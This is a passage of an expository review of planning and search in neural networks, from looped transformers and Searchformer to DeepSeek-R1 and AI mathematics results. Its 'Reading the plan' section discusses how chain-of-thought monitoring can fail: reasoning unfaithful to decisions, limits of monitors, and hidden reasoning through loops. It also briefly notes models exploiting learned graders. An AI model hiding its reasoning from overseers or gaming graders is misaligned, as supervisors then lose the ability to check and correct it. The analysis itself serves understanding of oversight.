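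Ideally the network would settle on the right answer and stay there. Such a state h* is called a fixed point and satisfies Φ(h*) = h*, where Φ is one loop. Yang and colleagues varied the number of loops during training and added a penalty that encouraged small deviations from the fixed point to shrink with every loop. This made extra loops reliable on addition problems. On GSM8K, it reduced the drop to about 8% and raised the peak by about 4%.

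Keeping an answer stable is different from using more time to solve a longer problem. The Sokoban agents solved more levels with extra computation, but Schwethelm and colleagues say that the encouraging results on simple algorithmic tasks have not carried over cleanly to language models. Sesodia and colleagues didn't test their networks with more loops than they used in training. The networks adjusted the number of hops per loop to the number of loops they were trained with, so extra loops might not extend the walk.

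Extra loops also slow the model down, because each must wait for the one before it. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that looping the middle of a model with 1.1 billion weights eight times takes 6.4 times as much computation per token. Standard methods also store attention data separately for every loop, so a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could handle only 16 texts of about 4,000 tokens at once, compared with 105 without loops.

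### Small recursive networks on ARC-AGI

Some much smaller networks use loops to solve puzzles without producing any text. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI set shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer a rule from them and apply it to a new grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network with 27 million weights that learned from about 1,000 examples and could solve ARC puzzles, Sudoku and complex mazes. The network's design was inspired by the brain and has two recurrent parts, one of which updates more often than the other.

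HRM's results seem to depend more on repetition than on the hierarchy in its name. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published an analysis called *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI*. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that later analyses attribute the gains largely to recurrence. Huang and colleagues similarly found that separate fast and slow states made language models more complicated without a reliable benefit.

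Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model dropped the hierarchy and used a single network with 7 million weights. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it works with the puzzle x, a draft answer y and working notes z, which are lists of numbers. The network first updates z several times, using x, y and the current z. It then uses y and z to produce a better draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, which lets it correct mistakes in earlier drafts.

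The model solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. These results are impressive for a network about 500 times smaller than Huginn, and they support the idea that repetition can replace many separate layers. But the network solves only grid puzzles, each of which has one correct answer. Its procedure also revises a single draft, whereas tree search keeps several options and can return to one it set aside.

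## Search carried out in written reasoning

A language model that reasons in text can set an option aside and return to it later, because everything it has written stays in its input. Each forward pass produces one token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. A result that took every layer to compute can therefore enter the first layer of the next pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary transformer has no other way to deepen its computation, since a longer prompt doesn't add layers.

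If a model has L layers and writes T tokens, its longest chain of dependent steps can reach about L × T layers. By the earlier estimate, running AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations one after another would take 16,000 layers. A 96-layer model passes that depth after 167 tokens. In practice it would need far more tokens, because it would have to write down all the visit counts and averages that the search program keeps in memory, and each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits.

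### A dead end and a return

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that has to make 14 from 2, 4 and 5 might write:

1. Target 14, numbers 2, 4, 5.
2. Try 5 + 4 = 9. This leaves 2 and 9.
3. 9 + 2 = 11, 9 − 2 = 7, 9 × 2 = 18. None of these is 14.
4. Go back to 2, 4, 5.
5. Try 5 × 2 = 10. This leaves 4 and 10.
6. 10 + 4 = 14. Target reached.

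To write line 4, the model only has to copy the numbers from line 1, which it can still read through attention. In MuZero, the surrounding program stored the alternatives, and the Tiny Recursive Model had nowhere to store them because it revised a single draft. In written reasoning, the text stores them, so each forward pass only has to do a small sum or a lookup. This is also why the Qwen models could solve star graphs with 20 steps once they were allowed to write out the path.

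There are 12 possible first steps in this problem (three pairs of numbers and four operations), each followed by four possible second steps. The model wrote out only two of the 12. The way it selects which to try first serves the same purpose as AlphaGo's policy. But the model has no equivalent of AlphaGo's simulator, so if it had written 5 × 2 = 12 in line 5, no program would have corrected it.

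### How much the written steps add in theory

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's expressive power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and still not reachability in a directed graph |
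| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking shuffles |
| About n² | Reachability in a directed graph |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time |

(A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The limits in the first two rows rest on the usual conjectures.)

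In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To take the next step, it has to find the symbol it last wrote in the current cell. This is awkward because attention computes averages, so at the i-th token the network holds x/i instead of the cell number x. Cell 3, for example, appears as 3/6 at the sixth token and as 3/12 at the twelfth.

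Merrill and Sabharwal get around this by also keeping 1/i, forming the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling removes i, so cell 3 becomes (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20 at both tokens. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if they stand for the same cell and less than 1 otherwise, so an attention head can pick out the matching tokens. But the product is already 0.997 for cells 3 and 4, and it is even closer to 1 for neighbouring cells further along the tape. The proof therefore assumes idealised attention that always selects the best match exactly. It also assumes two small changes to the standard design.

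Written steps and extra layers help with different problems. A number of layers that grows with log n is enough for reachability, but the same number of written tokens is not, because a layer works at every position at once and a token records only one result. Written reasoning can run for many steps in sequence, so it suits procedures that have to go one step at a time, such as evaluating a large logic circuit. It also takes a lot of compute, because each step requires a full pass through the model. Merrill and Sabharwal think that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be impractical.

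### Whether the words matter

He and colleagues tested whether the content of the extra tokens matters or whether they only give the model more time. In their task, the network combines up to 128 rotations of an object that has 60 possible orientations. Complexity theorists believe that, for long sequences, no circuit of fixed depth can do better than guess the final orientation.

Four-layer transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, at every length tested. Replacing this writing with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). The number of tokens was the same, so the accuracy depended on their content.

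Networks that wrote nothing could follow about the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight. He and colleagues also trained four-layer networks to write only every second orientation, every fourth, and so on, but none did better than guessing. Yet a four-layer network can follow 30 rotations in one pass, so combining two should have been easy. The likely cause is that these networks, unlike those that followed 30 rotations, were not corrected after every rotation during training.

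The same researchers removed the reasoning of four openly released language models on competition mathematics and forced them to answer at once. Their accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret than the one with rotations, because a page of filler may confuse a model trained to reason at length. In another test, Qwen3-32B kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its reasoning on one set of problems, and it answered 13%, 33% and 60% correctly. The part it kept already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. The final pass mostly copies an answer that the model worked out earlier in its writing.

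### Training on records of a search

The most direct way to teach a model to search in writing is to show it the steps of a search program. _Beyond A*_ (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) did this with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored. It next explores the one with the lowest c + h, where c is the number of moves taken to reach the position and h is an estimate of the number still needed. For Sokoban, h is the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target.

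The researchers turned each run of A* into text, with an entry each time the algorithm added a position to its list or explored one. Each entry includes the values of c and h, and the finished plan comes at the end. The researchers trained some transformers from scratch on these records and others on the plans alone.

They then trained one of the models to search in fewer steps. Their version of A* broke ties at random, so the model had learned to write different records for the same puzzle. They had it write 32 records for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model further on the records they kept. The model produced after three rounds of this is called Searchformer. The table gives results on 200 new Sokoban puzzles.

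| Model | Weights | Solved | Solved with an optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search record, then plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Plan only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

On the puzzles it solved optimally, Searchformer's records were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. It used fewer search steps but not less computation, because each entry takes A* a handful of machine instructions and takes Searchformer several passes through 45 million weights. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that simple hand-written solvers handle these puzzles easily.

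The last row of the table supports the proposal to some extent, since a network 17 times larger did about as well without writing out a search. Written search helped most when examples were scarce. In a similar experiment with mazes, the plan-only models got much worse with 100,000 training examples or fewer, while the models that wrote out a search stayed accurate. In more than 90% of the test mazes, the search models reproduced a search record thousands of tokens long without one wrong token. But these records can grow exponentially with plan length, which limits how far this kind of training can go.

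Searchformer learned from a competent algorithm, whereas Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) deliberately used weak ones in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They wrote 12 simple search strategies for Countdown and recorded 500,000 attempts, only 57% of which reached the target. A model with 250 million weights trained on these attempts, including the failures, solved 51% of new problems. The same model solved 26% when trained on 500,000 correct solutions without the search steps.

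The model did slightly worse than the average of the 12 strategies, but it made about two calculation errors per attempt, whereas their arithmetic was exact. The positions it visited overlapped only partly with those of any single strategy, so it wasn't simply copying one of them. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further, either on its own successful attempts or with a reward for correct and short ones, and accuracy rose by another five or six points. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original search had failed to solve, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

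The 4% is some evidence that a model can go beyond the searches it learned from, although the standard was low. Four numbers allow at most 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences of operations, so a program could try them all and solve every solvable problem almost instantly. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) builds on this work. When the model's search misses a necessary intermediate result, the method inserts that result into the text and lets the model continue.

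### Rewarding only the final answer

Records of a search exist only where someone already has a search program. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a language model without such records. The model had already learned to predict text, and the company gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A simple program checked each final answer or ran the code against tests. The company rewarded correct answers and the required format equally, but did not score the content of the reasoning. It had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, without success.

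For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, training used the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation are over the 16 attempts. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive score more likely and those of the others less likely. Suppose four attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. (If all 16 also earn the format reward, it cancels out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct attempt may include a dead end and a return, and then training reinforces the return along with the rest.

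If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The star-graph task has the same problem, but writing out the reasoning makes it easier to overcome. Before this training, the model already solved 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, so it had some successes to learn from, and each attempt could try a different route. After 10,400 updates and about 5.3 million attempts, the trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 77.9%.

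The model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although training did not reward length. At one point it began to use the word "wait" much more often. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example in which the model starts squaring both sides of an equation, stops partway, writes "wait" several times, and starts again from the original equation. The model had learned on its own to write the kind of step shown in line 4 of the Countdown trace.

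The model still benefited from help outside its own reasoning. When DeepSeek-AI had it answer each competition problem 16 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. The training may also have worked partly by making the model more reliable at methods the original model could already use. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts at equal numbers of tokens, which let the ordinary models make many short attempts. On one well-known set of mathematics problems, both kinds were about equally likely to produce at least one correct answer. The reasoning models did better on two newer and harder sets, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to better reasoning or earlier exposure to some of the problems.

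### Models that ignore their own look-ahead

A search, as defined for AlphaGo, generates options, follows their consequences and compares them. A model could write text that looks like all three without basing its decision on the comparison. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in four-in-a-row. Players take turns to fill any empty cell on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess.

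One study held a tournament between 27 language models and analyzed the 14 whose complete reasoning could be read. GPT-5 turned 9,696 pieces of reasoning into trees, with the moves a model considered at the first level, the replies it expected at the second, and so on. A person also transcribed 140 examples, and GPT-5's trees were identical to the person's in three quarters of them. Most of the others differed by a single move.

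Models that wrote larger search trees won more games. The advantage came from breadth, the number of first moves considered. When Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth, depth made no measurable difference. The models looked ahead 1.0 to 3.5 moves on average, counting each player's turn separately. Earlier researchers estimated that people look ahead 4 to 6 moves, but they inferred this from the moves people played, so the two ranges are only roughly comparable.

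The researchers then tested which way of using the tree best predicted a model's moves. In an invented example, move A looks worth 5 points at first, but the model has written down a reply that reduces it to −3. Move B looks worth 2 and is still worth 1 after the best reply. A player that uses its look-ahead picks B, and one that ignores it picks A. For every language model tested, the rule that ignores everything after the first move predicted the choices better. When only one of the two rules was right, the first-move rule was right 1,236 times and the look-ahead rule 512 times. Earlier research had found the opposite for human players.

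A final experiment deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose a move again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases, so the reasoning affects the move. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences reduced the rate of changed decisions to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well reduced the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

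This evidence is good but has gaps. The model wrote its paragraphs in order, so a verdict such as "this move is strong" may reflect deeper analysis earlier in the text. If so, deleting that analysis but keeping the verdict would change little, even though the analysis mattered. The short-sighted rule is also more far-sighted than its name suggests, because it counts lines of three, which show when an opponent is about to win. The evidence also excludes the tournament's strongest commercial models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

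Searchformer and the Countdown models search in the full sense, because their answers come from the routes they write out. The four-in-a-row players generated options and followed some of them, but there is little sign that they compared the outcomes. A model can be rewarded for winning or answering correctly even if its written search doesn't determine its move or answer.

### A dispute over long puzzles

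Shojaee and colleagues reported that written reasoning fails completely when puzzles get long enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and restacking blocks.

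On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle, both scored zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025), who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that much of this came from the design of the tests. His clearest objection is that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined the river puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, also criticises the use of these cases. The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

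Lawsen's second objection is that a full solution can be too long for the models to write. At about 10 tokens per move, solving 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. But most models failed before nine disks, which would take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop before they reach the limit. He cites one that wrote that it would leave out the remaining moves to avoid making the answer too long.

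Small errors also add up. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets T tokens right with probability p^T. For 10,000 tokens, an accuracy of 99.99% per token gives a 37% chance of a perfect answer, and 99.9% gives less than one chance in 20,000. Lawsen rejects this calculation as a basic limit, arguing that models can notice and adapt to their limitations. Models related to Searchformer produce thousands of tokens without a mistake, which shows that a transformer can be precise enough if it is trained on the task.

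Finally, he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. The solution is in many textbooks, so a model can write that program from memory. The test shows that the models knew the method, but not whether they could carry it out.

Neither side's main example provides much evidence about search. In the Tower of Hanoi, a fixed rule gives every next move, so the solver never has to choose between moves or backtrack. The puzzle tests whether a model can follow a procedure for a long time. The block puzzle is closer to planning, but its instructions asked for the shortest solution, which is harder to find, even though the checker accepted any valid one. All the models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't show where current models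 would fail.

### Familiar puzzles under other names

Planning researchers stop models from relying on familiarity with famous puzzles by replacing words such as "block" and "stack" with unrelated ones while keeping the rules the same. A classical planner, a search program that works on formally stated actions and goals, treats the reworded puzzle exactly like the original.

In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 98% of ordinary block-stacking problems and 53% of those with disguised names. A classical planner solved them all. A year later, Corrêa and colleagues used harder tasks from a planning competition, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong classical planner. GPT-5 and the other language models still did worse when the names were disguised, but their performance dropped less than that of earlier models.

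By the end of 2025, written reasoning had matched a dedicated search program on some formal planning tasks. This is the best evidence from language models for the planning claim, though their performance depended partly on recognising the words. The comparison also leaves out the difference in computation between the classical planner, a small program that runs on an ordinary processor, and the language model, which uses billions of weights for every token.

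### Reading the plan

If a model has to write its plan down, people can read it. Work by He and colleagues makes this more precise. On a task that no fixed number of forward passes can solve reliably, any accuracy above what those passes could reach must come from the content of the writing, so the model can't keep that part of its planning out of the text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 could follow a chain for only five to seven steps without writing. This limit is useful to supervisors because the model has to write to follow longer chains, and they can read what it writes.

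Even when the search is guaranteed to happen in the written reasoning, the text may not be in plain language or give the real reasons for a decision. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. To correct this in the later DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, and found that it slightly lowered performance. A developer who cares only about correct answers therefore has a small incentive to let the reasoning become harder to read.

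The four-in-a-row results suggest a different risk. A supervisor who read several moves of careful look-ahead would naturally assume the model had acted on it, and would often be wrong. Chen and colleagues likewise warn against treating reasoning as a transparent record. Automatic monitors are also limited. According to He and colleagues, a model that grades reasoning in a single pass can check it only if each step follows from the problem and a few earlier steps by a short computation. If the written reasoning skips a long calculation, the monitor would have to redo it.

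In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

Looping could remove the need for written reasoning. A model with a fixed number of loops has the same limit as a single pass, but the proof by Saunshi and colleagues implies that loops can replace the written tokens if the number of loops grows with the problem. The intermediate results would then be lists of numbers instead of words. Existing looped language models such as Huginn are far from doing this reliably.

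Researchers can sometimes read such hidden plans with probes, as they did with the Sokoban agents and the walks around a ring. In both cases they knew what the intermediate results should look like, so they could train the probes to find them. Nobody could supply the examples needed to train a probe to find a plan for proving a new theorem or running a company.

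## From board positions to problem statements and goals

AlphaGo's search depends on four things that the rules of Go supply: a complete state, a list of legal moves, an exact simulator and a final score. Most of these are missing when the task is to prove a new theorem or run a company. For a network to plan over problem statements and goals as AlphaGo plans over board positions, these four things have to come from other software, from people, or from what the network has learned.

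### What takes the place of the board

The table compares Go with three other problems. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language.

| | Go | A theorem in Lean | A program to write | A plan to cut a hospital's waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Recent board positions | Facts proved so far and goals still open | The code, its specification and the latest test results | Patients, staff, budgets and habits, only partly known |
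| Moves | At most 361 points, or a pass | Proof steps, with no limit on what they may introduce | Any edit | Whatever the managers can think of and pay for |
| Simulator | The rules | Lean | Running the code | Forecasts, or trying the plan on real patients |
| Score | A count of the board | Lean accepts the complete proof or doesn't | Tests passed | No agreed measure |

The theorem column, which follows the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the closest match to Go. Suppose the goal is to prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. In Lean, a tactic is a command that performs one step of a proof. The induction tactic replaces this goal with two new ones: to prove that the formula holds for n = 0, and to prove that if it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. Lean works out both new goals exactly, just as the rules of Go determine the position after a move.

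A proof has to settle every goal that a tactic creates, so a tactic that splits a goal into one trivial goal and one impossible goal is useless. The choice of steps is unlimited because a tactic may introduce any expression or intermediate claim. The reward is 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise, so the rules give no way to tell whether three open goals are closer to a finished proof than one.

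With programs, the weak point is the score. Running the code gives an exact result, but only for the inputs tested. A sorting function that drops repeated entries will pass every test if no test list contains repeats. Some specifications are also vague. Someone must decide what "make the checkout page easier to use" means before turning it into tests.

The hospital has none of the four in a usable form. A search program returns to the present position after each simulation, but a hospital that tries a new shift system for six months gets one result and can't go back to where it started. The managers may also disagree about whether shorter waits justify a higher cost. A language model can list options, predict what each would lead to and rate the outcomes, but the moves, the simulator and the score then all come from the same network, and nothing outside it would catch a mistake.

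### Why tree search fits language poorly

When DeepSeek-AI tried Monte Carlo tree search early in developing its reasoning model, it had neither a list of moves nor a score to work with. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does. The company limited the number of branches at each step, but this could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needs a value network to judge unfinished reasoning at every step, and the company found it hard to train one.

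Rewarding individual steps of the model's reasoning caused similar trouble. It is hard to say where one step ends, and harder to tell whether it is right. When a learned reward model assigns the rewards, the model being trained also learns to score well without reasoning better. DeepSeek-AI adds that its failures don't show these methods can't work.

In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel in May 2026, Eric Jang traced part of the problem to the selection formula. Its exploration bonus shrinks each time the search revisits a move, but a language model will hardly ever write the same step twice. If a step has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, it will repeat that step about once in a million attempts. Nearly every branch then has a visit count of 0 or 1, so its average value rests on a single estimate. AlphaGo Zero picks its move by visit counts, which would all tie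 here.

If each token counts as a move, moves do repeat. But a vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, a long argument runs to thousands of tokens, and most of the choices concern wording. Jang also suspects that the formula would be too greedy, favouring obvious thoughts that are correct but don't lead to a solution.

In Go, the value network can estimate at move 60 who will win, so the search can improve that move without playing the game to the end. A language model trained by checking its final answers gets one score for a whole text, which can exceed 100,000 tokens according to the introduction to the Eric Jang interview.

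Jang said that "the jury is still out" on tree search for language models. He expects looking ahead to work better in mathematics, where one can back up and see which paths seem promising, than in a business negotiation. He also described how developers get better moves for a network to imitate in games such as StarCraft, where tree search is impractical. They train a separate policy by trial and error to beat a fixed opponent, then train the main network to imitate that policy's moves. So a network can be given better moves to imitate without tree search, though this method also needs a great many games with a clear winner.

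Tree search and language models work together when a program can check every step. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used Lean's feedback both to train a language model and to guide a Monte Carlo tree search for proofs. Several of the researchers worked at DeepSeek-AI, whose attempt on ordinary text had failed. That failure therefore seems to have come more from the missing simulator and score than from any incompatibility between tree search and language models.

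### Planning for new goals after training with search

MCTS is not the only kind of explicit search, and it handles some planning problems badly. In a puzzle with one goal and no opponent, every simulation looks equally worthless until one of them reaches the goal. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, used a variant of A* instead. Their search always continues with the action that has the highest

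f(s,a) = g(s) + w · Q(s,a)

g(s) is minus the number of steps taken so far. Q(s,a) is a network's estimate of minus the number of steps left after taking action a in state s, and a weight w above 1 gives that estimate more influence on the search. When the search finds a plan, the training target for each action in it is minus the actual number of steps that were left, and the target for Q is never allowed to fall below what the search has achieved. Actions that lead to dead ends get a fixed penalty. The improved Q then guides the next search, in a cycle like AlphaGo Zero's.

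This network takes both the state and the goal as input, so it can handle a new goal without retraining, which the ChessBench network could not do. After training on block-stacking problems with fewer than 30 blocks, it solved problems with 488 blocks without search. An AlphaZero-style method did worse in the same experiments.

This comes close to the planning claim for formal problems, because a network with no search program handles new goals in problems far larger than those it trained on. But explicit search produced its training data, and programmers gave it every action with its exact effects. Its architecture also applies the same rules to every object, however many there are, so it didn't have to learn that a 400th block behaves like the fourth. Block stacking also has a simple general strategy, which is to put everything on the table and rebuild. No one expects a compact network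 to learn a perfect general strategy for Sokoban, and Aichmüller and colleagues treat the network there mainly as a way to speed up search.

### Two routes to an olympiad proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with six problems a year, nearly all of which require a proof. Two very different kinds of system have reached medal standard in it. The first, AlphaProof, carries AlphaGo's method over to Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes its training in roughly these stages:

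1. A language model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean, which yields about 80 million formal problems.
2. A second network proposes tactics, a search explores them, and Lean checks each result. The proofs that succeed become training examples, so the network improves and can prove harder statements.
3. Faced with a difficult problem T, the system generates many variants of it, such as special cases and generalisations. It then trains further on T and its variants alone.

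The last stage updates the weights while the system works on one problem, which neither extra layers nor a larger training set can do. The easier variants also serve as a curriculum, like the shorter branches in star graphs.

AlphaProof solved three of the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

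*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says that checking with Lean completely removes "hallucinations", meaning plausible but false reasoning. That is true of the proof, but Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

In the 2025 contest, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. They wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit, and each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind said its model, Gemini Deep Think, explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before settling on an answer. OpenAI credited new reinforcement learning methods and more computation while answering, but gave few details.

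| | AlphaProof, 2024 | Language models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Form of the proof | Lean | English |
| Known search | A program exploring tactics | Written reasoning, in parallel lines for Gemini |
| Check on each step | Lean | None outside the model that either company described |
| Final check | Lean | Human graders |
| Time | Up to three days | Two sessions of four and a half hours |

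The contests had different problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the language models were faster and worked without a formal language, a list of tactics or an exact simulator. This is a success for planning over problem statements, but it does not show that a network can do without outside search, because running several lines of reasoning and choosing one may involve a separate program that compares them.

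*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) trains a model in two stages of reinforcement learning. The first rewards correct final answers. In the second, another language model, DeepSeekMath-V2, grades the full proof, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a gap in its reasoning. Training reuses rare successful proofs and has the model repair recent failed ones. When the system solves a new problem, it also writes a proof, checks it for gaps and corrects it.

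So a learned grader replaces Lean as the source of the score. It can evaluate ordinary prose, which Lean can't, but it takes more compute than an answer check. A model may also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, a weakness DeepSeek-AI found when it tried learned judges for individual steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* shows how much a perfect judge would help on problems with numerical answers. On the 2024 competition problems, the finished model's answer was right 79.8% of the time. In 64 attempts, it found the right answer at least once for 90.0% of the problems, so a program that recognised correct answers would add about ten points. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 9.3%, and taking its most common answer over 64 attempts raised that only to 13.4%. Voting is weaker than perfect checking, but the comparison suggests that selecting among a model's answers helps when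 the model already reasons well and can't make up for poor reasoning.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a good student can find in an afternoon, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946. Paul Erdős had studied how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a number of points in a plane, and conjectured that a certain grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found noticeably better arrangements, and nine outside mathematicians checked and shortened its proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. The maximum number of pairs is still unknown, because the best proven upper limit is well above what the new arrangements achieve.

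The solution uses number systems that mathematicians normally apply to other questions. The model kept the scale fixed and moved to increasingly rich systems. The more obvious approach, taking ever larger pieces of one system, leads back to Erdős's grid. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, said that a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, think to translate the grid into number systems, and know a specialised theory well. According to The Decoder, he credited the model with unusual patience and very broad technical knowledge.

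An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) makes a similar but more critical point, that the model cleverly combined existing ideas from several fields but introduced no new techniques. For the proposal, this suggests that broad training data helped. The role of patience is less clear, because it could mean one very long piece of reasoning or thousands of attempts with a program choosing among them.

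The percolation result from autumn 2026 comes with more information about how people can check it. Take a grid that extends forever in d dimensions and keep each link with probability p. Above some critical value of p the surviving links contain an infinite connected cluster, and below it they don't. The conjecture is that at exactly the critical value there is no infinite cluster. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions and in high dimensions, but Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «AI solves a ‘holy grail’ problem from probability theory»*, notes that dimensions 3 to 10 had resisted them. (This is not the percolation theorem by five mathematicians in Quanta Magazine's *‘Stunning’ Percolation Proof Solves Decades-Old Puzzle About Phase Transitions*.)

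According to the blog Combinatorics and more, Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan showed in 2024 that the conjecture would follow from a statement about networks so much more general that many mathematicians expected someone to find a counterexample. A document by Anthropic's model Claude contains a claimed proof of the general statement, with a Lean verification. People had therefore already found the first half of the argument, the reduction of the conjecture to that statement.

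The forum thread *Achievements of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* quotes the most direct account of how such a proof came about, a statement from one repository of Lean code. According to the statement, Claude models wrote all the definitions, theorem statements and proofs, working autonomously under the direction of Justin Leder, and no human wrote or edited the code. Lean had checked the code and other AI systems had reviewed it, but no independent mathematician had refereed it. The statement also warns that Lean's check doesn't cover whether the definitions express the intended mathematics, and it asks readers to check the definitions for themselves.

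Lean's role here resembles its role in AlphaProof, except that a language model writing code replaces the tree search over tactics. But "under the direction of" could mean a single instruction or weeks of steering, and the statement doesn't include the number of failed attempts that came first.

Other reports from the same months mention human direction or surrounding software without saying how much they contributed:

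- Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, after OpenAI told it not to give up.
- An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis didn't succeed but produced a new result in number theory. TechSpot reports that 60 copies of Claude examined different approaches and checked the work, while the researchers offered mostly encouragement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that this was more evidence of AI doing research and not only solving set problems.
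- Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, describes a proposed solution that a group of OpenAI agents reached in 88 hours. It built on earlier human research, and people dispute how much of it counts as an AI discovery.

A program that sends 60 copies of a model down different paths and has them check one another's work is doing explicit search, even if every path consists of written reasoning.

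Solutions to some of these problems are also very easy to score. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* covers a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that functions of a certain kind can always be reversed. Anthropic's model Fable produced a formula, and anyone with algebra software can test whether it has the required form and sends two different inputs to the same output. The test takes seconds, even though finding the formula may take enormous effort. Few plans outside mathematics are so much easier to check than to find.

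### How much the surrounding software can matter

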